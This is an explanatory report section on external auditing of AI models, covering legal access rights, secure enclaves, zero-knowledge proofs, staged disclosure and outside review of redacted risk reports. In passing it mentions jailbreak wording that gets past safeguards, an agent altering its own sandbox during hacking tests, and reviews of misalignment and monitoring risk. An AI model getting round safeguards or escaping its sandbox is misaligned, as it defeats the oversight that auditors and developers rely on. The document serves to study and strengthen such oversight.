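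Filters meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with hacking also interfered at first with the AI agents that the investigators were using to read the transcripts, until OpenAI switched the filters off for them. OpenAI also raised the rate limit on the investigators' account from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Without such help, an auditor with the same transcripts could have learned much less from them.

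OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

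Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in other outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they worked as OpenAI's advisers.

### Who can require access

OpenAI chose to give the investigators access. Whether a developer must give anyone access depends on who requests it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders, and governments have the strongest claim to access.

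The European Commission has the clearest legal right to access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as summarised on the Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer must comply or face a fine. The Commission can use this power when the information the developer has supplied is not enough, or when the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk. A draft of the detailed rules, reported in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, said the Commission could also request access to model weights and the computers that host a model.

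For more routine audits, the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have adequate access, information, time and resources. Its examples of access include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The Code doesn't specify how much access is adequate in practice. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as an existing one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signing the Code is optional, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives August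 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for the models the Code covers, including by demanding access.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A developer that knows the government can block a release has a strong reason to volunteer access.

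Private auditors in the United States depend on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed a law that would place evaluators inside the leading companies.

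| Arrangement | Who gets access | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Yes, with fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | No, developers may comply with the Act in other ways |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The US government | No, though the government has other ways to apply pressure |
| Commitments due by December 31, 2026 | Auditors hired by six companies | No |
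| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Evaluators embedded in companies | Not unless Congress passes such a law |

The only binding right in this list belongs to a public authority, so an independent auditor has no right to insist if a developer turns them away.

### When the developer picks its examiner

Critics object that structured access lets a developer choose its examiners, decide what they may ask and see what they test. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the OpenAI investigation posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the report can't count as independent because OpenAI could cut passages it disliked, end the arrangement, or leave these investigators out next time. The investigators' admission about future invitations supports part of this objection. Their report still contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company's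 control had limits.

A developer can weaken an audit without dishonesty by preferring auditors who are quick and easy to work with. In the invented example from earlier, an auditor with limited access catches a serious flaw 60% of the time. Suppose that is an average, with half the available auditors catching the flaw 80% of the time and the other half 40%. If the developer picks one of the weaker auditors, the check prevents 2.0 units of harm instead of 3.0, while the leak risk still adds 1.0, so the check's net value falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

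Legal rights of access deal with this most directly. When the European Commission appoints its own experts, the developer can neither choose them nor turn them away. But the Commission is likely to use this power only when it has serious doubts, not for every release. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that governments could go further and require developers to let outsiders study any widely used model. In reply to the charge that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, Shevlane argues that publishing a model lets everyone use it without giving anyone a say in how others use it. Regulators can provide that say by setting the rules for access, much as governments stop shops from selling alcohol to children.

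Brundage and colleagues propose a pool of accredited auditors. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor, and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more demand for audits, but financial auditing offers a precedent. Accreditation sets a minimum standard and leaves the developer free to pick the most lenient auditor who meets it. In the example, the full 3.0 units return only if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor at random from the pool, and more return if the oversight body removes the weaker half. Bucknall and Trager had already suggested an independent organisation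 between developers and researchers, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) urged policymakers to create an independently run access programme.

Publishing what each auditor could see would be cheaper and could start at once. Goyal and colleagues cite a proposal for "audit cards", which would record the type and level of access behind each evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and which of four levels of assurance it provides. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do. These disclosures wouldn't force a developer to grant more access, but they would stop it from presenting a narrow check as a thorough one. Wijk and colleagues'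 report already lists the excluded topics, the free credits, the limits on quotation and the pressure the investigators felt, and much of the criticism of the investigation draws on those disclosures.

None of these measures stops a developer from learning an auditor's tests by watching them run. An independent body could keep the detailed logs and show them to the developer only if there were signs of theft. The developer would still enforce limits on queries and outgoing data. It would then know how much an auditor had used the model but not what the auditor had asked, as long as it could not read the queries on its own machines.

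## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proof

An auditor can keep a test secret from the developer by running it in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The enclave can run the developer's model on the auditor's questions without showing the questions to the developer or the model's weights to the auditor.

### Secrets on both sides

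*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a privacy problem as arising when one side needs information that the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when this happens in both directions. The developer wants to hide its weights, design and training methods, some of which the auditor may need. The auditor wants to hide the test questions, but the developer needs assurance that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits, which usually requires watching the test.

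Some test questions have to stay secret because they contain hazardous knowledge, and others because of contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and its developer has trained away the failures on half of the test questions, the test will show a failure rate of only 5%. Contamination can happen by accident if a developer stores the queries it receives and later trains on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

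Knowing how a test works can be enough to cheat on it. Volkswagen fitted some cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and cut emissions only during those tests. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an AI developer would find cheating easier, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

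Some developers promise certain customers not to store their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify such a promise. When the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2024, they did not rely on one. They used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from OpenAI's servers.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a developer that knows how an auditor works can offer better help. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving auditors more access and information would bring much of the same benefit while preserving their independence. This is less convincing once a test has found a fault, since the developer may need to see the failed questions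 to fix it. The auditor can then hand over those questions and write new ones.

Besides enclaves, *TRUCE* (2024) describes an arrangement in which a trusted intermediary holds both the model and the test. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary with their most valuable secrets, and holding both would make it a target for theft. An enclave replaces most of that trust in people with trust in hardware.

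### How the hardware keeps a secret

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

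Encryption hides the data but doesn't show what the program will do with it, so both sides also need attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of which program is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes, and each side compares it with the list it expects. Each attestation request includes a new random number that the signed reply must repeat, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

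A fingerprint is useful only if people know which program it belongs to. The usual solution is to publish source code that compiles to an identical file, and so an identical fingerprint, every time. If someone substitutes another program, one outsider can expose the mismatch by rebuilding the published code. Even the right program may be unsafe if it allows remote logins or unrestricted outgoing messages, so enclave software has to leave those features out.

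### An evaluation step by step

Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation that runs as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it independently.
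4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side supplies a fake model or fake test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side sends its code and its encrypted weights or questions into the enclave.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

Reviewing the code that runs a model is awkward because it can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by breaking the code into elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that reveal nothing about the model and can't send data anywhere. The developer blacks out the sensitive passages, and a checking program confirms that they use only operations from an approved list. The auditor then knows that the hidden code can't send out the questions, but not what it calculates. An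 auditor can hide scoring code in the same way.

An enclave does not hide code automatically. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor needs an unencrypted program to start with. This can be a small public program that fetches the secret code in encrypted form.

### What each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If its secret keys leak, someone could forge an attestation. Outsiders also can't rebuild the chip's lowest layers of software, because the manufacturer keeps that code private. But Trask and colleagues note that every user of the chip has the same low-level software, so a cloud company can't quietly change it for one victim. They conclude that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees.

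That conclusion assumes the hardware works as intended, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, interfere with a running enclave, or mislead the processor about its memory. In October 2025 university researchers announced an attack that needed only inexpensive equipment and physical access to the machine. They extracted attestation keys from recent Intel server processors and, on AMD ones, signing keys from software running inside an enclave. Because an attestation identifies the software versions in use, each side can refuse to use a machine with a known flaw, but repairing the flaw doesn't recover weights that someone has already copied.

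Because enclaves can be attacked physically, it matters who owns the data centre. If the developer runs the enclave in its own data centre, the one party with a motive to read the auditor's questions has physical access to the hardware. Using a third company's data centre would remove that access, but the developer would then have to send its weights there.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, which makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three types of enclave has an independent 2% chance of being broken. An attacker who wanted to fake the result on all three would succeed with a probability of 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But an attacker who wanted the weights or the questions would need only one broken enclave, and the chance of that rises from 2% to

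1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

Running an audit on several systems therefore suits a dispute about whether a result is honest better than a test with dangerous questions.

### From stand-ins to a real model

In 2024 OpenMined tested the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The partners used public stand-ins for their secrets, with GPT-2 replacing an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset replacing the institute's test (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). With everyone on a call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. OpenMined's later account, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), says only that the run took under two hours. Neither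 figure helps much in estimating how long it would take to test a modern model, because GPT-2 is tiny. The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, and the researcher who wrote the evaluation could still see GPT-2's design.

The first evaluation with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. One tester, the AI auditing research institute AVERI, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.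 According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the model's responses either.

Isaac and colleagues write that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the model and exposing the test. The technical report by Trask and colleagues, half of whose 30 authors worked for Google, describes less complete protection. The team judged it too difficult to rewrite the model using only openly published components, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation, which was part of the evidence that the cloud was behaving properly.

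Trask and colleagues published no safety scores, prompt counts or measurements of the extra computation. Their figure for the extra computation, under 5%, comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. The pilot's main achievement was persuading a developer and two testers to put real secrets into the same enclave. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

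The test ran on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it would need

2,000 ÷ 80 = 25

such chips just to hold the weights. The chips would also have to communicate, and the 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between them could reveal something about a model's design.

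Governments have begun to take an interest. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). In November OpenMined and Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, held an event with European Commission staff that included a proposal for a European pilot. Regular use is still some way off, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

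### Speed and cost

Schnabl and colleagues measured their prototype using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran it in Amazon's enclaves, which used ordinary processors without GPUs. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
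| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over 8 minutes on the GPU. Nearly all of the delay comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores outside an enclave. It cost 2.2 times as much as those cores because it needed a larger machine. With the enclave, the system cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that their system cost 21.7 times as much, but that figure compares ordinary processors without an enclave to a GPU.

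Enclaves that include GPUs have since made much larger models practical. In 2026 Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs. It also tested vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves, so it has an interest in showing a small slowdown. The enclave added 6.7% to the running time for ordinary answers from GLM-5.1. With vllm-lens attached, it added 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% in a separate set of timings.

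The tool slows the enclave because it makes the CPU send the GPU hundreds of separate instructions for each token. Normally, the software saves time by recording the sequence once and then replaying it with a single instruction. A replay would skip the steps that copy out the activations, so the tool turns this shortcut off. An enclave has to encrypt everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU, so the extra messages add further delay.

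The enclave adds less delay than the tool. A task took 0.445 seconds with neither, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. The tool alone made the task take 3.5 times as long, and the enclave then added 38% to that. A developer that can accept the delay from letting an auditor read activations can probably accept the enclave's delay too. McCann-Sayles and Verma think engineers could reduce the delay by turning off the shortcut only for the layers under study.

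Enclaves may slow faster chips by a larger percentage. In tests published by Phala, which sells confidential computing, an enclave on NVIDIA's newer B300 chip reduced the speed of some language models by 13% to 22%, and of others by up to 25%. The chip calculates faster than its predecessors, but the speed of the encrypted connection has not increased as much. Even with a 25% slowdown, the added computing expense would be small compared with the cost of the people who design and grade a serious audit. It would be much larger if a developer had to serve all its customers from inside enclaves.

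### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, which commits the developer to one set of weights. It then runs a test on the model and produces a proof that those weights gave a particular score, such as 92%. The auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint, and the check will almost certainly fail if the developer used different weights or changed an answer.

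Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, so suppose a developer multiplies *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by *B*, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). It claims that the answer is *C*, with rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies each side of the claim by them:

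- *B* × (1, 2) = (2, 7), and *A* × (2, 7) = (16, 34)
- *C* × (1, 2) = (16, 34)

The results match. If the developer had changed the 12 in *C* to 13, the second line would have given (16, 36), and the auditor would have caught the error. The auditor would have missed it using the numbers 1 and 0, so the auditor draws the numbers from a huge range and the developer can't know them in advance. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the standard multiplication takes about 550 billion steps, while this check takes about 200 million. The auditor sees the matrices in this simple version, but a zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to make similar checks on numbers that stay hidden.

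Producing the proof is the slow step. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, a system that could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 one-pass questions would take 250 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per question. Later methods may be faster, but they would need to be much faster to match an enclave, which adds seconds or minutes to the same work. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described such proofs as orders of magnitude slower. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a fallback to use "if and when they mature".

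Zero-knowledge proofs also reveal the test to the developer, which has to run it to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues found that two leading proposals for zero-knowledge audits hid the model from the auditor but showed the developer the whole test. An auditor could prevent cheating on that test by withholding the questions until the developer had committed to its weights. But the auditor could not safely reuse the questions afterward, and should not reveal hazardous ones at all. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to public tests, where only the model is secret.

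In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using the same idea in arms control, to let an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspector compares the warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and detectors behind it count how many get through. These counts would reveal information about the design, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern. If a real warhead would give counts of 30, 70 and 50, the host loads the detectors with 70, 30 and 50. Every detector then shows 100, and the inspector learns only that the objects match.

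A host with a fake warhead might prepare a special set of detectors for it. To counter this, the inspector randomly assigns the detector sets to the objects, so the host has a 50% chance of being caught each round. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 1 in 1,000. The method depends on the reference warhead being real. An AI audit has a similar weak point, because a perfect proof about one set of weights is of little value if the developer's customers use another.

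### What an approved result can reveal

An enclave releases whatever the two sides have approved, including anything they failed to notice in it. A single score is fairly safe to release. A test of 1,000 pass-or-fail questions has only 1,001 possible scores, so the result carries less than ten bits of information, not much more than a single letter of text. But an auditor can learn little from a single score about why a model failed. In the August pilot, AVERI's staff read and graded the model's responses, so far more than a score left the enclave. Responses to questions about weapons can themselves be hazardous, and the enclave can't protect them once they are on the auditor's computers.

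Interpretability makes this harder, because activations are bulky and reveal more about the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives auditors selected measurements of a model's internals while limiting how much data can leave. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but the interface has yet to be built and tested.

A developer can also use repeated scores to mislead the public without seeing the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the one that did best. Suppose 27 versions would each pass 80% of questions in the long run, but luck shifts each score by about 4 points on a 100-question test. If the luck is independent, the best of the 27 will score about 88% on average. A sealed test would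 still allow this unless the auditor limited the number of attempts or published every result. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each result goes into a public log, where discarded attempts would be visible.

### Investigations without a fixed script

An enclave works best when both sides can agree on the whole program in advance. Much of the most useful auditing can't be planned this way, because what the auditor finds in one analysis determines the next. In the 2024 pilot, preparing and approving a single computation took about 27 of the 28 minutes. At that rate, preparing and approving 200 analyses for an investigation would take 90 hours, more than half of the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues consider a reasonable minimum for an audit.

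The two sides could approve a set of tools instead of approving each analysis separately. Pour Demain's design lets an auditor record activations, alter them and calculate some gradients, within limits on outgoing data. The auditor can then choose the inputs and the order of the work. But a fixed set of tools can't cover every method an auditor might need, and more flexible tools make it harder to be sure what could leak.

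*Auditor in a box* describes another approach, in which an openly available language model does the auditing inside the enclave. The AI auditor can look at both sides' secrets, decide what to examine next and release only the kind of answer the two sides have agreed on. Both sides can inspect the AI auditor beforehand, though they can't reliably predict its behavior from its weights. It may also miss things, as the AI investigator in *AuditBench* often did.

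Hidden tests create a particular problem when the model can act, because a developer that can't see inside the enclave can't watch for signs that a hacking test is going wrong. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help, because if a model changed its own sandbox, the system would no longer match the attestation and would stop. But the fingerprints they describe record each layer of software as it loads, so they would not necessarily reveal a change to a program that was already running. Attestation also can't detect harm that a model does through a permitted connection. A hacking test in an enclave would still need a sealed network and a live monitor, and the monitor would also have to run inside the enclave to keep the questions secret.

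### Linking the test to the deployed model

A sealed test shows how one set of weights performed on one occasion. A developer could submit a cautious version of its model for the test and sell a more helpful one to customers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial reason to do this, and that auditors could detect it if each version had a reliable identifier, which need not reveal anything about the model. In the August pilot, Google itself loaded the weights into the enclave, and the procedure Trask and colleagues describe does not compare them with the weights Google uses to serve customers.

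Schnabl and colleagues extend attestation to everyday use. After an audit, the public log holds the tested model's fingerprint and score. The developer then serves customers from a second enclave, which computes the fingerprint of the weights it receives and won't start unless that fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model. Parts of this already exist commercially. Microsoft runs a service that publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

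A matching fingerprint can only show that two files are identical. If a developer changes one weight to fix a minor fault, the fingerprint changes completely and the old audit no longer applies, even if the model behaves the same way. Schnabl and colleagues allow one exception, in which an enclave compresses a model and attests that the smaller version came from the original. An audit of the smaller version can then replace an audit of the full one. In their tests, though, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the uncompressed one, partly because of other differences between the set-ups. Passing a dangerous-capability test in compressed form would therefore be weak evidence that the full model was safe.

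The match also has to cover more than the weights. A developer could keep the same model but weaken its filters or rewrite its system prompt, and customers would get a less safe product with an unchanged fingerprint. But if the attestation covers those parts too, every urgent change to a filter breaks the link to the audit until someone approves the new version. The auditor could shorten the delay by approving filter updates under a quicker procedure and saving the full audit for changes to the weights.

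## Staged disclosure

A secure enclave can keep a test hidden while it runs, but once the result leaves, somebody has to decide who may see it. With staged disclosure, the people who can reduce the danger hear about a finding before the public does, and the public often never gets the most hazardous details.

### The procedure in software security

Security researchers developed this approach for software flaws and call it coordinated disclosure. It usually works as follows:

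1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The researcher sets a deadline, or agrees on one with the maintainer.
3. The maintainer writes a fix and sends it to users.
4. The researcher publishes a general description, and later the technical details.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If they don't, the team normally publishes anyway, which gives maintainers a reason to act quickly. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the team cuts the 90 days to seven. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without describing the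 flaw.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Coordinated disclosure works best when one party can fix the flaw and the fix makes the details harmless. Jailbreaks often meet neither condition, because one attack may work on several companies' models and developers can usually block it only partly. A researcher may therefore have to warn several developers, and each recipient makes a leak more likely. The researcher and the developers also need to agree on what counts as a fix. For example, they could require that new variations on the attack succeed less than 1% of the time.

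A dangerous capability is even harder to deal with, because a developer can't patch knowledge the way it patches a fault. It can add filters or delay the release, but other companies' models may soon have the same ability. Some of the people best placed to reduce the danger work outside AI. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen their customers more carefully. People like these need to know roughly what models can do, even before anyone has a complete remedy.

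The deadline also becomes harder to enforce. If Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, users can stop using the product, but the public would have no such defence if a tester published the details of how a model helps with a biological weapon. Without a deadline, however, the developer could delay indefinitely. One compromise is to set a deadline only for publishing the general finding, including how serious it is and what the developer has done about it, and to withhold the details for as long as they remain dangerous.

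### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial with novices, proposed rules for reporting biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should receive it.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, field, general method, models tested, participants' experience, an example task, main findings and limitations |
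| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | The full threat model (who might attack and by what steps), detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, mainly the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets |

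A hypothetical example shows how the tiers work. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 private questions about why laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. With the safeguards off, the model answers 62% correctly, compared with 40% for expert virologists. Fine-tuning raises its score to 71%. With the safeguards on, it answers 3% and refuses the rest. A red-teamer then finds a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards half the time.

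The developer could tell the public that it tested virology troubleshooting and that the model outscored the experts 62% to 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. It could print one question with the name of the virus blacked out, and warn that written answers don't prove laboratory skill. Trusted networks would also learn which steps of an attack the questions covered, how the scores varied by topic, and how fine-tuning had raised them. The questions themselves and the wording that defeats the safeguards would stay in the third tier. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of the wording after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

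The red-teamer's discovery also affects the first tier. The Forum advises against publicly naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, though it allows for naming models that are already available. A developer reporting on its own new model can hardly hide which model it means, so it would probably leave out the weakness instead. If it still published the 3% figure, readers would conclude that the safeguards worked, even though the developer knew a way around them. It should withhold that figure too, or say that its assessment of the safeguards is incomplete.

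The tiers can also reveal information by omission, because readers could learn to treat a short report as a sign of a dangerous model. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because others need to check the claim. But when a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the level of risk.

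The Forum presents the tiers as general recommendations, and they have not settled every case. It recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks, but Hong and colleagues published theirs after approval from a board that included a Forum representative. The Forum also wants training data kept private both to prevent misuse and because the data are commercially valuable, so an outsider who learns only that a developer withheld something can't tell which reason applied.

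### What government institutes recommend

The Forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so is safe. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's innovation department (ISED) and published by a network of government AI institutes, instead recommends being as open as possible by default. The difference matters most when an item's risk is uncertain, because the Forum would keep it private while ISED's guidance requires evaluators to have a reason for withholding it.

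ISED gives three main reasons for not publishing a safety test in full: the test contains dangerous knowledge, the results would teach people how to attack a model, or the questions would end up in future training data. To limit the last problem, ISED suggests keeping a large part of the test private and leaving it with an impartial body. If a model then scored 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally difficult private ones, its training data probably included the public questions.

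For weapons tests, ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps publish artificial examples. Evaluators can send the details of a jailbreak to the developer or a government institute. The public should still learn three things that don't help an attacker: who paid for or controlled the test, which version of the model the evaluators used, and how uncertain the result is. For example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a plausible accuracy range of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right is not clearly better.

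### Outside readers

Readers of a redacted report may see that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds. An outside reader with the full text can tell them. In October 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could compare them.

A review from October 2026 shows what such a reader can add. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to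 Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still can't study those examples, but it now knows that they count against Anthropic's monitoring. A statement that the cuts were "reasonable" would have been much less useful, because a cut can be justified on security grounds and still remove the most important evidence.

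Outside readers can also catch misleading wording. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to an internal survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence from outside the report.

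An outside reader who can judge a developer's redactions to a report still can't judge what the developer never included in it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Access to the developer's records and staff would help reviewers identify omissions, and METR has since received much more of this access.

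Giving evaluators more access does not guarantee a fuller public account. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

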